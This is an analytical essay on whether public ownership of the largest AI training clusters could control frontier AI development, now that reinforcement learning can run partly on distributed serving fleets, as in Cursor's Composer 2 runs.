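# What counts as an AI training facility when models improve through reinforcement learning and test-time compute

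## Why the largest training clusters became the thing to control

An AI training facility is, loosely, a data center where a company trains artificial intelligence models. The term has no settled definition, which matters outside the industry mainly because it affects the debate over who should own these sites. In the past few years, a number of writers and politicians have proposed putting advanced AI under public control. In the most limited version, the state would take over only the largest training sites and leave everything else in private hands, including the data centers that run models for customers. The appeal is that if building the most capable models requires access to one of a few sites, a government that owns those sites can control who builds such models without also having to run services like chatbots.

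### Chips, weights and the stages of training

Today's AI models are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights. After that, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone who copies the file containing them has a working copy. The arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. People in the field call this computing power "compute" and measure a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2 four years earlier.

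Developers train AI models in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, in a very large body of text and other data. Post-training covers all the training after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the scores on its attempts determine how its weights change. Inference means running the model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question, while the weights stay fixed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence and says that post-training typically needs much less compute than pretraining. The policy debate took shape while that was still true, before reinforcement learning grew a great deal.

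Developers needed large single-site clusters for pretraining. A single chip would take too long to process the data, so developers divide the work among thousands. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own slice of the text. Each group calculates how to change the weights to reduce errors on its slice. The groups then average their proposed changes, and all apply the same update before starting the next step. The data in each exchange is about as large as the model. For 100 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes, which would take 16 seconds to send once over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take more than eighteen days, with expensive chips idle for much of that time. Very large models require even more communication, because each copy spans many chips that must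 also exchange intermediate results within each step.

Developers therefore use dense clusters, with many AI chips at one site and links fast enough for them to work as one machine. Sastry and colleagues say developers concentrate their clusters geographically because of communication overhead. Belfield cites an experiment in which a model of only 1.3 billion weights trained 1.7 to 2.3 times slower when the work was spread out in a federated arrangement.

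Inference, which means running a trained model for customers, can be spread over many data centers, because one copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips and one customer's request does not have to wait for another's. Sastry and colleagues collect industry estimates that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of AI workloads at the chip designer Nvidia and 90 percent at Amazon's cloud business. Training was the smaller part of AI computing even then, but unlike inference, much of it had to happen in one place at one time.

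### Why policy settled on compute

A government that wants to influence which models exist could in principle target data, algorithms, skilled people or compute. One advantage of compute was that it tracked capability. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's prediction error falls as its training compute, data and size increase. Developers responded by using more compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The scaling laws also meant that regulators could use compute as a rough signal of what a model might be able to do before anyone had tested it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 took this approach in October 2023, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

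Compute was also more practical to control than the other inputs. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make it easier to govern, and their list has become the standard account.

The first reason for controlling the largest clusters is that they can be detected. A large AI cluster holds tens of thousands of chips and draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Its owner needs permits, a grid connection and up to several billion dollars. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. It also describes the limits of detection. A satellite image shows a building and its cooling plant but not the work going on inside, most large data centers held general-purpose machines, and an owner determined to hide a cluster might put it underground.

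Chips are also excludable, since whoever has one can stop others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Algorithms are not, because a published idea is easy to copy. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed for this reason. Quantifiability is the most straightforward of the four properties. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, while no comparable measure exists for a research team's talent.

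The last property is a concentrated supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML alone built the lithography machines TSMC depended on, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics processors. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each of the controlled dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

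The four properties support governing compute in general, because a chip in a serving data center is just as countable and excludable as one in a training cluster, and it came from the same factory. Sastry and colleagues also give a further argument for focusing on the training site. Individual copies of a finished model run on relatively little hardware, so an authority will struggle to find them all. Developers may publish the weights, and thieves may steal them. Some dangers, such as a design for a pathogen, result from a single use. The authority therefore does better to act before the weights exist, when the developer still needs a great deal of hardware working together.

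Belfield expected that a frontier training run, one that produces a leading-edge model, could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. Its data center would hold the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100 chips, draw 5 gigawatts and require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. On those numbers, even fewer companies could afford a frontier run, and a regulator would have five to ten to watch.

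### The atomic precedent

People usually cite the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which the U.S. Congress passed after the atomic bomb, as the example of a law that put a technology's chokepoint into public ownership. The Act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and made the Commission "exclusive owner" of all plants for producing fissionable material, which meant plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material the Commission added. It exempted research facilities that the Commission judged unable to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable period.

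Congress gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material under US jurisdiction, as well as the plants, and provided compensation for the previous holders of the material. Laboratories could keep fissionable material on their premises but could not own it. For ores and other source material, the Act relied mainly on licenses for transfer. Making or acquiring production equipment also required a license. The Commission could hire contractors to produce material in its own facilities if they accepted frequent inspection and did not subcontract without permission.

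Congress soon changed that arrangement. In 1954 it rewrote the Act to let private firms commercialize nuclear technology, and the ownership rule, as it later stood in *42 USC 2061*, also exempts plants that the Commission licenses. A 1964 law then allowed private ownership of the material. The government no longer had to own the material or the facilities, but according to the notes in the U.S. Code, the 1964 law did not reduce its power to regulate them.

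Sastry and colleagues compare AI training to uranium enrichment, with the chip as a centrifuge and the data center as the enrichment plant. But they note that knowing how a bomb works has seldom been enough to build one, whereas published weights would let a person with moderate expertise skip the expensive training. The drafters of 1946 could take title to every gram of plutonium because plutonium can't be copied. A state that owned the data centers would still have to worry about copies of the weights.

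Charles Jennings, a former chief executive of an AI company, is the best-known advocate of the atomic model. In *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, a 2023 Politico essay, he called on the United States to "nationalize key parts of AI" under a new body, the Humane AI Commission. He compared the most advanced models to nuclear reactors and said that leaving them to the big technology companies would be like Truman handing the bomb to Westinghouse. *To Whom Does the World Belong*, a 2024 Boston Review essay, also drew the atomic comparison and noted the feature that matters for clusters, which is that the federal government was "owner, not operator" and outsourced most of the work. A hostile summary on the website OODA Loop also describes the model as public infrastructure run by private firms, and treats the history of the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning.

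Ufberg reports in *What AI nationalization could really look like* (Fast Company, June 2026) that Jennings has since come to favor something closer to drug approval, in which companies keep their systems and experts review the most powerful ones before release. Others had never wanted government ownership. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, finds that the analogy with fission "breaks down rather quickly", although he thinks institutions that descend from the Manhattan Project could still be useful. In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic draw their lesson from the 1954 revision, which put private industry under a single federal regulator.

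### What the state would own

Proposals for public control differ in how much the state would take over. The most centralized option is a single government project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how such a project might report dangers and pause itself, without taking a side on whether it should exist. In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the government might monopolize the computing resources for frontier training under the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president steer scarce supplies toward national defense. This would effectively ban frontier runs elsewhere without changing who owns any company,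 though she adds that its feasibility is contested.

Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading companies. It would build one central cluster, train a frontier model there under tight security, and possibly pass the weights to licensed bodies in each member country. He compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. The licensed bodies would fine-tune the model for their own purposes, so some post-training would take place outside the central cluster from the beginning. They would also sell access to the model, while inspectors watched for copying and for fine-tuning that added dangerous abilities.

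Several proposals in 2026 called for nationalizing the AI companies themselves. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would make public ownership a condition of any bailout. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes nationalizing the two companies only if investors abandon them. It would then split each one, running research like a national laboratory and computing like a water or power utility, so the public would also own the machines that serve users. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) bases its case on comparing AI to weapons of mass destruction. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of major AI companies, payable into a public fund with voting rights. A federal shareholding would have precedent. Fortune (2026) cites a Cato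 Institute estimate that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies.

Many observers doubt that the state will take formal ownership. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls government consolidation of frontier development legally, politically and practically unlikely. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a slow escalation through reporting rules, conditions on training runs and classified work, with seizure reserved for a crisis. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to soft forms of nationalization as much as hard ones, arguing that both replace competition with political judgment and give officials some control over what models may output.

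Few people have argued in detail for owning only the largest training clusters. The idea appears in pieces in Jennings's "key parts", Belfield's central cluster, and the footnote on the Defense Production Act. It still deserves attention because it is the cheapest form of ownership, disrupts private business the least, and follows naturally from how people came to think about compute.

### The argument in four premises

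The case for owning the clusters alone needs all of the following to be true.

1. The most capable models come from very large pretraining runs.
2. Such runs need a few dense, identifiable sites.
3. Inspectors can tell those sites apart from data centers that serve customers.
4. Anyone shut out of them cannot reach the frontier by another route.

When large training runs are concentrated at a few sites, the state can take over those sites. A clear line between training and serving limits how much it has to take over. But if developers can reach the frontier without such a site, the state will have spent a lot of money on buildings that give it little control.

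The evidence for these premises was uneven even in 2024. Scaling laws gave good support to the link between compute and capability, and in 2025 the AI developer Anthropic still maintained that capabilities grow predictably with the compute and energy that go into training. But that claim is about training as a whole, so it would hold even if most of the compute went into reinforcement learning. Belfield acknowledged that his scenarios depended on training needing a few sites, and said they would be "much less motivating" if scaling laws failed or distributed training advanced.

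The distinction between training and inference had the least support. Sastry and colleagues wrote that both require centralized, high-performance systems in data centers when done at large scale, which makes it harder to justify controlling only one kind of facility.

The same paper noted in passing another route to the frontier: a smaller model can match a larger one by making many attempts, if there is a good way of choosing among them. Even the two schemes closest to cluster ownership would keep rivals out by restricting the supply of chips to everyone else, rather than through the clusters themselves. Belfield would have the newest chips go preferentially, and perhaps eventually exclusively, to the partnership for a set period. The mechanism Hastings-Woodhouse describes works through control over the distribution of computing resources. Restricting chips in this way is a far larger undertaking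 than buying a few sites.

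## Reinforcement-learning runs: how they work and how large they have become

When people first argued for controlling the largest clusters, pretraining used nearly all training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates its share at 90 to 99 percent when the EU was drafting its AI Act. The premise that the most capable models come from very large pretraining runs was therefore largely accurate at the time. Reinforcement learning now uses a lot of compute too. It also uses chips differently, because much of the work is running the model rather than changing it.

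### One step of a run

A reinforcement-learning run repeats the same step many times. The model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the scores are used to change the model's weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1-Zero model for 8,000 steps. Each attempt at a task is called a rollout. The chips that generate rollouts are the rollout fleet, and the chips that calculate new weights from the scored rollouts are the trainer. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) carried out several runs on open models and published the settings in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*. One run, on a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, used 192 chips to generate rollouts and 64 to train. Each batch held 32 problems with 16 rollouts apiece, or 512 in total.

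The cycle starts with prompts. Each prompt is only a task, so developers have to build a way to check the result, whereas in pretraining the next token in the text is the right answer. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how this was done for SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks. Its creators started from 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects and kept a change only if it made some of the project's failing tests pass and broke nothing else. The model gets the unrepaired code and a description of the problem, and the tests determine whether its repair works. Only 21,336 tasks passed all the filters. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source for its V3.2 model.

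For each prompt, the fleet generates a group of rollouts, usually 8 or 16, though Chen and colleagues mention 64 for very hard programming tasks. In a coding task, the model repeatedly writes some text, issues a command and reads the output, sometimes through hundreds of commands. The commands run in a sandbox, which is an isolated machine. Patel and AJ (2025) say in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that most such environments need ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

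Each finished rollout then gets a reward. For code, this can be as simple as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. For an essay or a piece of advice, another model grades the result against a rubric, which also takes AI chips. *Thomson* (2026) reports setting aside 32 Nvidia B200 chips for judging throughout every reinforcement-learning stage of the Thomson 1 models.

A reward means little by itself, because an easy task earns the same 1 as a hard one. The most common open method for turning rewards into a training signal is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. It compares each rollout with the others in its group:

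Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage. Suppose two of the eight rollouts in a group pass. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. Each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failing one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The trainer changes the weights so that the tokens in the two passing rollouts become more probable and the tokens in the other six less probable, in proportion to these numbers. An older method, PPO, uses a second model to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory that model would need but requires several rollouts for every prompt.

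If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group even though generating it took as much compute as any other. This happens often. In a run that Chen and colleagues carried out with the open model GLM-5, every rollout passed on 55 percent of the problems, on average. Tasks also get too easy as the model improves. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its own models for it, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that its model came to solve most of its training problems partway through the run. The company responded by choosing and creating harder tasks as the run went on, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version.

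Developers also adjust the formula. Cursor dropped the division by σ when it trained Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when every rollout in a group is equally correct, the rewards differ only in small things such as coding style, and dividing by a tiny σ magnifies these differences. If seven rollouts have a reward of 1 and an eighth has 1.01, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of about 2.65, more than a correct answer received in the earlier example. Without the division, its advantage is less than 0.01.

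The step ends with weight synchronization, in which the trainer sends the updated weights to the rollout fleet. The fleet then uses them for the next batch.

### Asynchronous runs and stale rollouts

If the fleet generating rollouts and the trainer updating the model strictly take turns, one group of chips is always idle. A batch also isn't complete until its slowest rollout finishes, and Chen and colleagues saw one rollout take 7,500 seconds, just over two hours. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ReFlow*, measured chips sitting idle for up to 60 percent of each step in a small test with eight chips.

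Most developers of large runs therefore let the fleet and the trainer work at the same time. The fleet keeps generating rollouts, the trainer takes finished ones from a queue, and new weights reach the fleet while other rollouts are still in progress. The drawback is staleness, the gap between the version of the weights that produced a rollout and the version the trainer is now updating. A rollout that began under version 100 and reaches the trainer at version 104 is four steps stale. The basic method assumes that the current model produced the rollout. If an older version did, the trainer is rewarding or penalizing choices the current model might no longer make, and enough stale rollouts can make training unstable.

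There is no agreed limit on staleness. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 16 steps in their two largest experiments, while many of the systems that Tian and colleagues review allow only one. Tian and colleagues also find that, past a certain point, more staleness saves little time and still makes the data worse. For Composer 2, Cursor kept staleness low by sending weights quickly and swapping them in mid-rollout, so that the later part of a long attempt came from a fresher version. The company is stricter when it trains on the reactions of live users. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* explains that this signal is noisy even with current weights, and that old data would make training harder.

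Staleness matters for the ownership argument because a fleet that can work with slightly old weights does not have to be next to the trainer.

### FLOP and chip time give different answers

Whether a reinforcement-learning run is mostly training or mostly inference depends on the unit of measurement.

Generating one token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for that token. Each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active. A training update on the same token takes about 6N FLOP, with 2N to run the model forward and 4N to work backward and calculate how each weight should change. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses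 these figures and so counts 8N for every reinforcement-learning token. If the trainer uses each token once, generation accounts for 2N of the 8N, or 25 percent.

Chips do the two jobs with very different efficiency, however. A model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch weights from memory and then does fairly little arithmetic with them. In training, the whole rollout already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together and spends far more of its time calculating. Engineers measure this as utilization, the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate that it achieves in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that utilization is 5 percent in generation and 40 percent in training. Chip time is proportional to FLOP divided by utilization:

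| | FLOP per token | Utilization | Relative chip time | Share of FLOP | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2N | 5% | 2N / 0.05 = 40N | 25% | 73% |
| Training update | 6N | 40% | 6N / 0.40 = 15N | 75% | 27% |

The same run is three-quarters training by arithmetic and nearly three-quarters inference by chip time.

Discarded rollouts raise generation's share of both FLOP and chip time, because the developer generates them but never trains on them. In the Qwen3 run, Chen and colleagues launched more rollouts than they needed, stopped once they had enough, and threw away 60 percent. If the discarded rollouts were as long as the rest, the fleet generated 2.5 tokens for every token that the trainer used. For each trained token, generation would then take 5N FLOP and the update 6N, so generation would account for 45 percent of the FLOP and, at the same utilization, 87 percent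 of the chip time. Reusing rollouts lowers generation's share. Tian and colleagues train on some recent rollouts more than once to reduce the amount of generation. If a trainer used every token twice, generation would fall to 14 percent of the FLOP and 57 percent of the chip time.

Real runs vary widely. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that generation can take around 80 percent of total training time. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the rollout fleet had three-quarters of the chips in the Qwen3 run, half in the GLM-5 run, and a third in the later stages of a run on Nvidia's GB300 chips. The rollout fleet was the bottleneck in all three runs. The GLM-5 trainer spent 74 percent of its time waiting for usable rollouts. The Qwen3 trainer reached a utilization of 10.5 percent, well below the 40 percent in the example, partly because the engineers had given up some of its efficiency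 to speed up generation. These experiments used open-source software and at most a few hundred chips, and the leading developers have presumably tuned their systems better. Still, I don't expect any fixed percentage to hold across runs.

The choice of unit also matters for regulation, because a rule based on FLOP would measure the same run differently from one based on chips or megawatts. The EU's guidelines for general-purpose models let developers calculate FLOP from the number of chips, the hours they ran and their utilization. Thomson 1's developers used this method and calculated 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for their larger model, with the judging chips listed separately. The accuracy of such a total depends on the utilization figure for each stage.

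### How large the runs have become

OpenAI made the public case for reinforcement learning at scale in September 2024, when it announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces the company's chart, which shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rising with training compute in one panel and with the compute used to answer in the other. The chart gives no comparison with the compute used to pretrain the base model.

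In mid-2025, Patel and AJ still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining. Figures for individual models since then vary widely. Some are outside estimates by Epoch AI or by Kourabi and Patel. Others come from Cursor, in one case through Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a marketing firm's blog post that repeats the company's claim.

| Model | What the figure covers | Size relative to pretraining | Whose pretraining it counts | Source |
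|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Reasoning training | Under 10% | GPT-4o's | Epoch AI, estimate |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | About 20% | Its base model's | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Post-training at launch | Under 5% | Its own | Kourabi and Patel, estimate |
| Qwen models, early 2026 | Post-training | About 5% | Their own | Kourabi and Patel, estimate |
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training | Over 100% | An unnamed base model's | Cursor, via Digital Applied |
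| Composer 2.5 | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | About 570% | Moonshot's, for the Kimi base | Cursor |

The o1 figure is the weakest of the six because Epoch AI is not certain that o1 started from GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not published the compute involved. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Growth that fast can only last while the runs are small. A run that starts at a tenth of pretraining catches up after one tenfold increase, and from then on the developer needs whole new clusters to sustain that growth.

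Cursor says it scaled reinforcement learning by over 20 times for Composer 1.5. It also says that post-training used more compute than pretraining, but gives no FLOP figure for this claim. Composer 1.5 used the same pretrained model as Composer 1, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that a Cursor researcher avoided the question of which model that was. The model's size matters because post-training could easily exceed the pretraining compute of a small model, but exceeding that of a large one would be remarkable.

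Cursor built Composer 2.5 on a public base model, Kimi K2.5, and states that 85 percent of the compute went into "additional training and RL". That figure includes continued pretraining on next-token prediction, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is smaller, but unknown. According to AI Insight Log's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, Cursor's chart divides the other 15 percent equally between Kimi K2 and the further training that turned it into K2.5.

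This allows a rough estimate in FLOP. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Kimi K2 was pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters and 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was 7.5 percent of the total, the total was about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and Cursor's part was about 3.4 × 10^25, more than all of GPT-4's training. The estimate assumes that Cursor's chart counts FLOP. If it counts chip time, Cursor's share of the FLOP would be smaller than the chart shows, because generation has low chip utilization. Digital Applied also reports that the open base accounts for one quarter of the compute and Cursor's training for three quarters. That split apparently comes from Lee Robinson of Cursor and may refer to an earlier model.

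Less is public about the largest developers. Anthropic's chief science officer has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That would have put them below the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order. But the total does not show how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and the table's shares for OpenAI and Google are outsiders' guesses.

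Even a full breakdown by stage would omit some compute. Epoch AI points to the compute used to train reward models, which score rollouts, and to generate synthetic text. GPT-4o generated the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, using about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Much of this work is inference, and it can happen well before the training run that benefits from it.

### How far the result depends on the base model

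The best evidence against the first premise concerns OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel write that the company used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. If they are right, OpenAI stayed at or near the frontier for those 18 months without a successful new pretraining run. This is their account rather than OpenAI's, and the doubt about o1's base model applies here too.

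Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that GPT-5 probably took less total training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on useful tasks such as coding and search. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

Small amounts of reinforcement learning can have large effects. In Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 at its high setting, accuracy rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Part of that gain came from o1 reasoning for longer when answering. Epoch AI judges that spending the same amount of compute on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. These results come from the early stage of reinforcement learning, when runs used little compute, and the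 philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the returns get much worse as the runs grow.

Composer is a cleaner test because two of its versions share a known base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Kimi K2.5 scored 50.8 percent in Moonshot's own tests. Composer 2 scored 61.7 percent and Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 percent, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 69.4 percent but well behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 82.7 percent. The gains were less even on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in several programming languages. Moonshot reported 73.0 percent for Kimi K2.5, and Composer 2 scored only slightly higher at 73.7 percent, while Composer 2.5 reached 79.8 percent. So a company got close to the frontier in one field by further training a model that another company had pretrained.

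The base model still matters. If it never solves a task, every rollout in a GRPO group fails, every advantage is zero, and the run has nothing to reinforce. What the base model can already do some of the time therefore limits what it can learn next. Some researchers go further and argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach with enough tries. If so, the average score should rise while the best result out of many attempts stays flat. Cursor saw both rise for Composer 2, and Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions. This is evidence against the strong version of the argument, at least for coding, but it comes from one company's test of its own model.

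Cursor also tested directly whether better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive. It took a smaller Qwen coding model with 30 billion weights and continued its pretraining on code at three levels of compute. It then gave each version a short round of training on worked examples, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower prediction error beforehand earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. Because the experiment compared only three versions of one model, which differed in how much code they had seen, it is stronger evidence about specialized preparation than about giant general runs.

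*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covers a wider range of combinations, using small models that play chess. For each model size and total budget, the researchers looked for the best division between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to about 28 percent at 680 million. Divisions somewhat to either side of the optimum do nearly as well, but the upward trend is robust. The largest of these models has about one-fiftieth of Kimi K2.5's active parameters, so the trend can't be extended from chess to a frontier model with much confidence.

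A high share of post-training can mean that someone else paid for the pretraining, which helps explain the difference between 28 percent and Cursor's 85 percent. The chess researchers charged both stages to the same budget. Cursor got its base model free because Moonshot had published the weights, so it made sense for Cursor to put far more into later training than a developer paying for both stages would.

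Developers' decisions suggest that they still value new base models. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google have made significant gains from larger pretraining, and that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems. Cursor gained a lot from using Kimi K2.5, but it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total compute, which would be roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP on the estimate above. Cursor plans to use Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of a million H100 chips and is the kind of cluster that the ownership proposals are meant to cover.

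The first premise is therefore true only in a weaker form than the ownership argument needs. Large pretraining runs still produce better starting points, and a developer who wants to lead in every field probably needs access to a recent one. But the developer can use someone else's run and build several generations of models on it. Reinforcement learning is expensive too. Lambert warns that complete post-training at the frontier is getting too expensive for most researchers, much as pretraining had by early 2023, and Cursor said when it announced its partnership with SpaceX that a shortage of compute had been holding back its training. Compute still limits who can build the best models, but a growing share of it goes into work that a state would miss if it looked only for pretraining.

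## Running reinforcement learning on serving clusters in several places

Reinforcement learning does not all have to take place at the same few sites as pretraining, because only the trainer needs a dense cluster. Its growth therefore matters more to the ownership argument than it would if it were confined to those sites. The rollout fleet runs the model without changing it, as a serving fleet does for customers, and at least one company has trained a competitive model with a rollout fleet spread over two continents.

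### What a distant rollout fleet needs

Rollouts, like customers' requests, don't depend on one another, so copies of the model can generate them in different buildings or countries. The copies don't have to share anything until the trainer compares the rollouts' scores.

Little data travels back to the trainer. At four bytes per token, the text of a 100,000-token rollout is 400 kilobytes, so a batch of 512 such rollouts is about 200 megabytes. Far more data goes the other way, because the trainer produces new weights at every step and the fleet needs a recent version. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) calculate that a full copy of a model with 8 billion weights takes 1.3 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second, a speed typical of links inside a data center. At 1 gigabit per second, which is more typical between cloud providers, it takes 128 seconds. Generating a batch of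 rollouts in their example takes only 45 seconds, so at the slower speed the fleet would spend most of its time behind the trainer's latest version.

A distant fleet therefore needs enough inference capacity and a way to get updated weights quickly, but its chips don't have to be the newest or all of the same type.

### The Composer 2 run

The main case is Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor described in a technical report in March 2026. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's trillion-parameter open model, and continued its pretraining on code using Nvidia's B300 chips. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a system divided into four services that could run in different places: the trainer, inference, the sandboxes in which the model works, and evaluation. The reinforcement learning job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four.

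A single cluster calculated all the weight updates. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, generated the rollouts in clusters in the United States and Europe. In a May 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks said the work was split this way because very large clusters in one place are hard to find. Dzhulgakov said a cluster twice the size would have been much harder to get than the one they had. Cassano said Cursor couldn't spread the trainer around the world, but it could spread the inference over small clusters wherever they were available.

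The weights traveled through ordinary cloud storage. After each training step, every group of chips in the trainer compared its part of the new weights with the version it had last uploaded, compressed the difference and put it in a shared folder. Each rollout cluster downloaded the differences and rebuilt the full model from them, with no direct connection to the trainer. The differences came to "a handful of gigabytes" per step, and each step took between 5 and 15 minutes. Dzhulgakov said delivery usually took under a minute, plus a pause of perhaps 30 seconds while the fleet swapped in the new weights.

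This arrangement also made the run less likely to stop by accident. Cursor reports many cases in which the inference or sandbox services failed partly or completely while the training job kept going. The same property would make the run harder for an owner to control, since closing one rollout site would only slow it. Closing the trainer would end the run, at least until the developer found another cluster.

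Cursor ran the sandboxes on the same platform that hosts its coding agents for customers. Each sandbox held a full development environment, and one cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of them. Cursor also ran a copy of its product's backend so that the model could train with the same tools it would later use for customers. Much of the reinforcement learning therefore took place on copies of Cursor's commercial service.

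Separating the trainer from the rollout fleet created a technical problem. Inference and training software add the same numbers in different orders, so rounding gives slightly different results. This is normally harmless, but Kimi K2.5 has 384 groups of weights, called experts, in each layer that uses them, and it uses only eight for a given token. A tiny difference can change which experts are chosen, and the trainer would then adjust an expert that had no part in producing the rollout. To prevent this, Fireworks' software sent back a list of the experts it had used for every token, and the trainer used the same ones unless that choice was implausible by its own calculations. Cursor also had the trainer use the fleet's number format for its forward calculations. A supplier of rollouts therefore needs spare chips and software whose results closely match the trainer's, which limits who can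 supply rollouts but doesn't limit where the chips can be.

Cursor also used chips from its serving fleet for training while the previous model, Composer 1.5, was still serving customers. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that when traffic was lowest, "we just grabbed some inference GPUs and put them to speed up training." He counted four clusters, compared with the three regions in the technical report. Fireworks AI quotes him elsewhere as saying "3 (sometimes 4)", which would fit a training fleet that grew when traffic was low. His account is first-hand evidence that serving chips contributed to a large reinforcement-learning run, although they supplemented the clusters Cursor was already using.

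Ruan and colleagues interpret Composer 2 as proof that reinforcement learning at this scale has to be spread out, because no single region could host the trainer, the inference fleet and all the sandboxes. Cassano instead explained the arrangement by what Cursor could find and afford, and he contrasted its tens of thousands of chips with the millions at the largest AI companies. A richer company might have put everything in one place.

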